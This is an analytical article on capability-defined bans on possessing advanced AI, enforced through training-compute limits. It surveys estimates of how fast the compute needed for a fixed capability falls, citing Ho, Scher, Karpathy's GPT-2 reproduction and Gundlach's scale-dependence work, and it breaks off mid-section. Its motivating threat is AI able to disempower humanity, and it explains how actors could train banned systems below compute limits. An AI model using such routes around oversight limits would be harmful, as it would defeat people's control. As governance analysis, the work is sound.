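# How the falling compute cost of reproducing an AI capability weakens bans on possessing it

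## Bans on possessing an AI capability, and why they are enforced through computing power

A possession ban forbids developing or holding something at all, rather than only using it. Some researchers want governments to forbid any company or state from building or keeping advanced AI systems that can do certain dangerous things. Such a ban is capability-defined, meaning that it covers any system with the forbidden capability, however it was made. Nobody can measure the capabilities of a system that does not exist yet, so the proposals instead control a measurable input, chiefly computing power. The computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling as methods improve.

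### Bans on use and bans on possession

Arms control has examples of both kinds of rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological or toxin weapons. It has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page, forbids development, production, stockpiling and use, and obliges members to destroy the weapons they already own. Both conventions define the weapons they ban by purpose, so a poison that nobody has yet invented will be covered as soon as someone makes it for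 a weapon. Inspectors cannot work from a purpose and need lists of what to inspect. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an overview from the treaty's own inspectorate, describes three schedules of toxic chemicals and precursors that the verification regime covers. The AI proposals also combine a broad prohibition with a narrower set of things to inspect.

AI law already includes rules on use. The EU AI Act, for example, prohibits certain practices involving AI systems. Advocates of a possession ban think such rules miss the danger that worries them most. Rules on use assume that a person decides how a system is used, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear systems capable enough to disempower humanity without anyone ordering it. Enforcement is also a problem. Barnett (2026), in *The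 Closing Window*, argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every machine that could run it, which is much harder than preventing its creation.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such a ban as a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article IV enforces the ban by prohibiting the training of an AI system with more than a set amount of computation. Under a clause in the definitions, anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

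### What there is to possess

A ban on possessing an AI capability has to apply to a model, which is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights as it goes to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model on new input, such as to answer a question or write a program.

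A model's weights are a file that people can copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Ordinary training also creates extra copies, because developers run many instances of a model on different chips and save checkpoints along the way. A state that trained a forbidden model and then deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so, whereas inspectors can watch a stock of nerve agent burn. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

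Even if every copy of a banned model were deleted, someone could make it again, because its ingredients would remain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing power) and adds the skilled people who combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so once published they can be copied almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing hardware, by contrast, is a physical good, and chip capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Besides destroying the model, a ban therefore has to stop anyone with enough chips, data and knowledge from making another.

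### Counting operations

People in the field say "compute" for computing power, and they usually count it in FLOP, floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of such steps in a training run. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. The two are related by simple multiplication:

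training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of running × share of peak speed achieved

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A thousand of them would need a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to be risky enough for extra duties. No real run achieves full speed. At half speed, which Scher and colleagues treat as realistic but optimistic, finishing the run in a year would take two thousand chips.

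The largest models need far more than that, since their developers want results in months. According to Barnett, training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 of these specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Sastry and colleagues put a single running copy at perhaps a few dozen. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 3 × 10¹¹ for a single inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. Inference takes up most of the industry's available compute, and a company that serves millions of customers needs thousands of chips for it, but someone who wants one secret copy does not. The proposals concentrate their controls on training because that is the stage at which a forbidden project is large enough to detect.

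### Why compute stands in for capability

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to base limits on what a trained system can do, but that no one can confidently predict this before training, so they use computational resources as "an available proxy". An inspector can learn much more by testing a finished model than from the computing power used to train it, but if the tests find a banned capability, the developer has already broken the ban on possessing it.

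By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute in advance from the planned architecture and the amount of training data, and has good reason to do so carefully before committing thousands of chips and millions of dollars. Outsiders can also check the figure. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company can verify how much computing a customer has done without looking at the customer's data or model design, whereas a test of capabilities may require access to both.

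The hardware also makes bans easier to enforce. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a later NVIDIA chip, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, so a large training site is hard to hide. Whoever holds the chips can prevent others from using them. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, which they cannot do with talent or ideas. A very small number of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so there are few places a new supply could come from. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some sites may be underground or inside other industrial facilities, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is running there.

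Enforcing a ban through compute makes sense only if compute affects capability. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws. By training many models of different sizes, researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers add compute, data and parameters. Lower error tends to bring better performance on real tasks, and better performance tends to bring more potential for harm. Each of these relationships is approximate. Particular abilities can appear abruptly while the error falls smoothly, and harm depends heavily on who has the model and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, examining models above the threshold more closely before deciding what to do about them.

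A compute limit must be set more accurately for a possession ban than for a filter. A badly set filter makes some developers do unnecessary paperwork and lets some models escape a test they should have had, but a badly set ban lets a developer build the forbidden system within the rules. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly guards against this by requiring inspectors to approve medium-sized runs below the limit and allowing the treaty's technical body to pause one that shows worrying abilities, but smaller runs need no approval and no one monitors them.

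### The banned capability and the controlled input

One argument for enforcing a ban through compute is that developers cannot easily cheat on a compute limit, because with a given set of methods, a smaller training run yields a weaker model. But researchers find better architectures, training procedures and data, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress and distinguish it from deliberate evasion. The distinction is fair, but it will not help an inspector much, because the limit becomes less effective either way.

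Let *C* be the least training compute needed, at a given date, to reach the banned capability, and let *L* be the legal limit on a training run. The limit works while *L* is smaller than *C*. If drafters set *L* at a tenth of *C*, a tenfold gain in efficiency brings *C* down to *L*, and from then on somebody can produce the banned system without exceeding the limit. Now let *U* be the compute that a group can assemble from machines too small for anyone to monitor. Once *C* drops below *U*, unmonitored groups can reach the capability, and lowering *L* does not stop them. *U* also rises as chips get cheaper, because each dollar buys more operations. Barnett describes both problems and follows the second to the point where a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Control through compute would probably be infeasible by then.

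A ban defined by capability can stand unchanged for decades. The draft treaty's "by any means" would cover a superintelligence built in a garage as fully as one built in a data centre. But enforcement relies on a limit on training runs, a register of chips and a cluster size for inspectors to look for, and these go out of date. If nobody revises them, the ban still binds everyone, but inspectors can no longer tell who is breaking it.

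By contrast, inspectors can enforce a ban that sets a fixed compute limit as well in year ten as in year one, provided they can still find the chips, but the models that developers may lawfully train under the limit keep getting better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on computing power will not pause AI development, even if it is set below the level in common use, because better data and algorithms will keep raising capability.

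The obvious fix is to tie the compute limit to the capability and keep revising it. The EU AI Act does this for its reporting and testing duties. Its legal category is a model with "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than a set amount of compute is presumed to belong to it. The European Commission may amend that amount to reflect algorithmic improvements. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise lets its technical body change the limits. But revision works only if someone knows roughly what *C* is. Nobody knows this for a capability that hasn't been built yet, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why they chose a conservative limit.

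*C* can also fall without any advance in training, because a developer can let a finished model reason longer, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that extra computation at inference might cut the training compute a capability requires to a hundredth, and finds that none of the main threshold regimes, whether in force, revoked or still emerging, addresses inference. The hundredfold figure is illustrative, not measured. Heavy inference may also need a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice, and Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful for a first screening.

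A ban that relies on compute therefore lasts only a limited time unless something renews it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result by looking at hardware growth. In its economic model, rival powers agree to pause, but compute keeps growing, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier and the other side has less time to respond. A falling *C* would shorten both times further. How long a ban can last depends on how fast *C* falls and whether anything can stop that decline.

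## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen

Most published estimates of how fast *C* falls lie between about 2× and 20× a year. At 3× a year, a developer needs a third of the training compute that the same capability took a year earlier. If a ban's legal limit starts at a tenth of *C*, then *C* falls to that limit in about 25 months at 3× a year, and in about nine months at 20× a year.

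Researchers infer how fast *C* has fallen from the release dates, test scores and estimated training compute of released models, since nobody observes *C* directly. The compute figures are often the least reliable of these data, because many developers keep them secret and outsiders have to estimate them from a model's size and the amount of training data.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

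*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), by Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, separates two rates that are both called "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better software, including training data as well as algorithms, improves the most capable models at a given amount of compute.

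Researchers can measure catch-up progress from released models. Measuring frontier progress, or how much the methods of 2026 add at the largest scale, would require training a model of 2026 size with the methods of, say, 2020, and no company will pay for that. Researchers usually train small models with the old methods instead and extrapolate. They then express the result as effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP.

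Catch-up progress may well be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the capability is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can use the leader's model to write training data for its own. But Scher notes that extra compute may bring little at the frontier, in which case better software would matter more there. Once anyone has built a banned system, catch-up progress is the relevant rate for a possession ban, because it determines how soon someone else can build the system with less compute.

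### Early estimates from images and text

In an influential 2020 paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute newer image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7× a year.

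Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results in 2022 and found a faster rate, with the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halving every nine months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from four to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.5× reduction in compute per year, with an interval of 1.4× to 8×.

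The standard reference for language models is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed error in predicting text halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× fall each year (1.8× to 6.4×), usually rounded to 3×. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Post-training has become far more important since 2023, so the 3× figure now misses a large part of what developers do to get more from a given amount of compute.

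### Fitting one equation to capability, compute and date

Error in predicting text is also a long way from anything a treaty would ban. Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, come closer, but the best models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and after that it cannot tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing many benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

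score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The team estimated capabilities and difficulties using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 release of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has 2.65.

The next step relates capability to training compute, *F*:

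capability = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability a developer gains by multiplying compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, the team needed models built with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average *k* was 0.168. They could then calculate *b* for any model from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models at any given time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.

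To turn this into a fall in compute, hold capability fixed and compare one year's methods with the next year's:

*k* × log *F*₁ + *b*₁ = *k* × log *F*₂ + *b*₂

*F*₁ ÷ *F*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) ÷ *k*) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

So a year of better software added as much capability as using six times the training compute would have. A developer could therefore match the previous year's capability with a sixth of the compute.

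This result depends heavily on *k* because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly fall of 4×, while the Llama 3.1 family gives a *k* of 0.12 and a yearly fall of 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the error ranges run from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. The estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models.

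Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. If the team follows the models with the highest *b* at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the rate becomes 9× (3× to 40×). If they estimate *k* from every model with a compute figure, *k* rises to 0.22 and the rate among the most capable models drops to 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×). That lower rate probably understates progress, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20× (7× to 40×), but it also separates the effects of compute and methods poorly.

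All these versions assume that better software saves the same factor at every scale, which the team lacked the data to test.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

In the second method, the researcher picks a score and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against date. The points should fall roughly along a line, and its slope gives the yearly rate of decline. This method needs no equation linking capability to compute.

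As a check on their main result, Ho and colleagues divided their capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line in each band that had enough models. The estimated fall in compute ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they called the method "quite unreliable". For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed about equally well, but GPT-5 took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a fall of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. The gap arose because the two companies used very different amounts of compute, not because training became five times more efficient in that month.

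Scher made this his main method. He took compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, published by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. Using models released between March 2023 and September 2025, he fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. At the median slope, the compute needed fell 16× a year, or halved every 2.9 months. His average, weighted toward the levels he trusted more, was 57× a year, or a halving every two months. He rounds this to 60× in his title.

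He checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³. The second model came out about seven and a half months after the first, took an eleventh of the compute to train and did better on the tests. But it is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text to complete the index. Generating the extra text uses compute, which offsets some of the saving in training.

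One critic argued that the result came mainly from two outliers, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the average had changed a lot for dropping two models. At the 45-point level, the fitted rate was about 30,000× a year, partly because Grok 3 reached that level first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. The rate at that level was still very high without Grok 3.

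The critic also thought the method could not be reliable because its results ranged from 1.15× at one level to more than 19,000× at another. Scher answered that he had no confidence in the exact number, but that most of the results were well above the 3× he had previously believed. This is a good argument against a 3× rate of catch-up progress, but it does much less to show whether the true rate is 10× or 60×.

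The method may overstate how fast the compute requirement has fallen. It picks out the model that took the least compute at each level, so an error that makes a model seem to have needed too little can set the trend, while an error in the other direction usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200× because a few compute figures were wrong. Developers of later models have also had more chance to tune them to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepts both points. The index also favoured skills such as operating software tools, which hardly anyone was training models for in 2023, so it makes the older models look weaker.

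Scher and his critic disagreed more about reasoning models. The critic thought that training compute was no longer a good measure of cost, because these models use so much compute when they run. Scher counts the change as real progress and expects the running costs to be small compared with the budgets of many bad actors. His view is more useful for a ban that limits training runs, since such a limit does not count the compute used to run a model.

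After weighing his results against earlier work, Scher settled on 20× a year rather than 60×, and put an 80% chance on the rate lying between 2× and 200×.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

A single model with a well-documented cost avoids some of these problems. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours. At $8 an hour each, that cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported beating GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, with nanochat, his small open-source training program. Training took 3.04 hours on one rented machine with eight H100s and cost about $73. Willison (2026) quotes his figures for both runs. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

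In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each contributed. The chips' rated speeds allow a rough split. Google rated a TPU v3 unit at 420 trillion operations per second, so OpenAI's training run would have used about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at full speed. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion in the 16-bit format common in training, so Karpathy's run would have used about 8.7 × 10¹⁹. That is 94 times fewer operations, and each one cost about 6.3 times less. This implies that software improved by 1.9× a year and hardware by 1.3×. The hardware figure matches a separate estimate that Tadepalli cites.

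Even the factor of 94 includes savings from software that keeps chips closer to their peak speed, which cuts the bill without reducing the number of operations needed to train the model. If Karpathy's run achieved twice the share of peak speed that OpenAI's did, training compute itself fell 47-fold, or 1.7× a year. At the largest companies, this kind of work can leave measured efficiency unchanged. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes engineers working hard just to keep their share of peak speed steady as chips get faster.

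When Karpathy launched nanochat in October 2025, passing GPT-2 took about 12 hours at $24 an hour, as Willison reported in *nanochat*. The project's leaderboard shows 2.91 hours on 2 February 2026 and 2.76 hours three days later, and Blockchain News reported a two-hour run that Karpathy announced on 5 March. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), an AI-generated summary of a hobbyist's training run, puts the record at 1.65 hours by June, or about $40 at the same rental price. This sevenfold fall in about eight months is less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting point was a simple program that nobody had yet tuned and many of the early improvements came from an older project, modded-nanogpt.

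That older project runs a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error in the least time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, or roughly 6.5× a year. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Contestants can also use tricks that help only with this one target.

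Over the full seven years, the GPT-2 case gives a software rate of just under 2×, well below Scher's estimate and even the 6× from the combined benchmarks. The choice of GPT-2 as the target explains at least part of the gap. GPT-2 has no instruction-following or reasoning to reproduce, so the case leaves out everything developers have learned about post-training. Some improvements also save more compute at scales larger than GPT-2's.

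### Comparing the published rates

Tadepalli cites two further estimates from 2025. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied how long a task AI models can complete, and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.6× a year (2× to 37×). Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the scale of the largest models. They could account for a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2× a year. Most of that gain came from innovations that save more compute at larger scales. The experiment did not cover data or post-training.

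In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the literature on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls for Epoch AI's newsletter. The error ranges of the estimates he collected ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess, meant to include post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He acknowledged that this number is uncertain, and he accepted Whitfill's point that one of his earlier papers could have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine because it treated all developers as equally good at any given date.

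| Estimate | Capability held fixed | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on images | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Error in predicting text | 2.2× | – |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Length of task completed | 3.6× | 2–37× (95%) |
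| Ho and colleagues, fitted equation | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, cheapest models | Combined benchmarks | 10× | 2–400× across bands |
| Scher, median of levels | Intelligence Index | 16× | – |
| Scher, overall judgement | General capability | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, overall judgement | General capability | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The newer estimates are higher, but this does not show that progress has sped up, because the older studies mostly measured image recognition or text prediction, while the newer ones use benchmarks that reward post-training. The newer studies are closer to the capabilities that worry treaty drafters. Ho still thinks there is a decent case that the compute needed falls by at least several times a year, because different methods support it. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two took about the same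 amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a fall of 2× to 5× a year.

Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, still uses a lower rate of about 2.5× a year, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×. His average gives half its weight to the cost of running models and the rest to pre-training and image recognition. The rate is a reasonable input for his question of whether AI could speed up its own development, but it leaves out most of post-training's effect on *C*. A drafter who needs a single planning figure would do better with Ho's 10×, and should allow for an error of a factor of five in either direction.

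The evidence on acceleration is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. But the best models also use more compute each year, so a faster rise in their capability doesn't necessarily mean a faster fall in *C*. Records for reaching a fixed target are a better test. In August, METR (2026) looked at several series of these records, including the GPT-2 contest and a similar one for image recognition. AI systems had contributed to the records in both, but neither showed a clear change in the rate of improvement. METR found this somewhat puzzling, given how well AI systems had done on individual optimisation problems.

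### Scher's forecast for September 2026

Scher also made a testable prediction. He started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in Scher's data. He predicted that a year later, the least training compute used by any model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic who had called the method unreliable made a similar prediction of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with a range of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

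Artificial Analysis then introduced harder tests in version 4.0 of the index, and the top score dropped from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which copies the company's data, shows the model at 32.9 on that version. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1, which gives more weight to multi-step tasks, and LLMBase lists the same model at 25.4. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again on 4 September, less than four weeks before the forecast came due. The bar of 65 therefore can't be applied directly to the later versions. The fairest substitute is the same model's score on the version in use, which for the summer of 2026 is about 25.

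By then, much smaller models scored far above that bar. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 40 and the 31 July version scored 50. In August, Willison (2026) reported a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Capability spread quickly to smaller models, but a small model can still take a great deal of compute to train if its developers use enough data.

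A standard approximation of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. A token is a fragment of text, and the active parameters are those the model uses to process it. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters (Artificial Analysis, 2026). To match Scher's central forecast, DeepSeek would have had to train it on at most 2.4 trillion tokens, and Alibaba would have had to train Qwen 3.8 27B on at most 1.2 trillion. Alibaba had already used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 in 2024. With 18 trillion tokens, V4 Flash would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within Scher's interval but seven times his central figure. The Qwen model would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside the interval.

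Both models are much stronger than the forecast required, so a weaker one trained with less compute might have qualified. To meet the central forecast with 18 trillion tokens of training data, that model could have had at most about 1.8 billion active parameters. The forecast remains unresolved because published scores do not come with the training compute figures needed to identify the qualifying model that used the least compute.

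The starting point is also uncertain. The ten benchmark scores that LLMBase lists for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp average 57, well below the 65.9 that Scher used. If his figure was for a stronger version of the model, the correct threshold on the newer scale is above 25 and would be harder for a model trained with little compute to reach.

A scale that combines old and new benchmarks would make such forecasts easier to check. Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144 on this index, which ranked 10th of 142 models at its release and now ranks 100th of 242. Finding the model that reached 144 with the least training compute would still require reliable compute figures. A treaty body revising its limit would need the same figures, and would probably have to require developers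 to report them.

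## Whether the measured fall applies to a banned capability

Barnett's warning that small, unmonitored clusters could one day train catastrophically dangerous models depends on published measurements of falling compute requirements. Researchers made these measurements using text prediction, exam questions and other tests of general ability. A treaty would ban something more specific, such as the ability to carry out a large cyberattack unaided or to help someone build a biological weapon. For such a capability, *C* could fall more slowly or faster than the benchmark figures suggest, and for some capabilities it was low from the start.

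### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Most estimates of the yearly fall assume that a better method cuts compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of two designs. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, has direct access to every earlier token and underlies nearly all current language models. The Transformers they trained had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than commercial models.

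The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a prediction error of 5.3, and 26 times less to reach 4.4. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI places the two comparisons at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly quadrupled as compute rose 30-fold, which makes it a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose savings grow with the amount of compute used.

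The curves that the team fitted to each design have the form

error − 1.9 = *A* × compute^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not completely predictable. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as its own compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

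The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting the balance between model size and training data. Until 2022, many developers followed advice from OpenAI researchers and built models too large for the amount of text they trained on. A DeepMind team then showed that model size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduces the compute needed by nearly 10× at the largest scale they considered, and by much less at mid-range scales. Smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017 added little. The savings from four of them, measured separately, multiply to 3.4×, but the four together saved only 1.3×.

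These gains multiply to 21,400× relative to the LSTM when they are extended to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and combined with an allowance, taken from other studies, for one further innovation. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives the 2.23× a year already mentioned.

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended its curves across more than five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this heroic and points out that the strength of scale-dependence might change with scale. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs far less than Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. A revised version of the paper gives a central estimate of 3,360× for 2023. When the team changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total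 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Spread over eleven years, that range is only 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate is much more secure than the total, at least for the innovations the team studied.

If the biggest savings appear only at large scale, the headline rates overstate the gain for a group with a small budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the team's figures to estimate by how much. As the largest training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400×, or about 3.5× a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155×, or 1.9× a year, and nearly all of it comes from the switch to the Transformer. Anyone who starts today already has the Transformer, so they can't gain from that switch again.

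Scale-dependence affects *C* in two opposite ways. A capability that now takes an enormous run could need far less compute after one new scale-dependent innovation, because such innovations save the most compute in large runs. But as *C* falls, the capability needs only smaller runs, where later innovations of the same kind save less. The decline should then slow as *C* approaches the amount of compute a small group can obtain, and a drafter who projects a rate measured on very large runs will expect small groups to gain the capability earlier than they do.

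Forethought thinks the 2025 experiments may even understate how much the savings depend on scale. The experiments assumed that mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, gives the same 2× saving at every scale. Two other studies estimated its saving at 7× and 20×, and both found that it grew with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models, also seems to work poorly below a certain model size, although nobody has measured how its savings vary with compute.

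*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) takes the opposite view of what this means for small developers. In its economic model, developers with modest budgets eventually catch up with the largest ones, as long as progress shared across the field doesn't stop completely. Scale-dependent progress rescales one of the growth rates but doesn't change that outcome. That may well be right in the long run, but a ban is meant to gain a certain number of years, and scale-dependence could still add several.

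### Why modest capabilities became cheap

Released models show a similar split between large and small runs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with a regression:

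log-odds of score = 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that the whole field shares, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the remainder is specific to one model. Each term corresponds to a compute saving of 10^(term ÷ 0.79). The period term is 0.69 higher for the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) than for the first (ending in September 2023), so shared progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5. That is roughly 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

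This figure is uncertain. The term for the middle period is as high as the term for the last, so on this estimate shared progress stopped after the first half of 2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only about 2.2×, and the underlying effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

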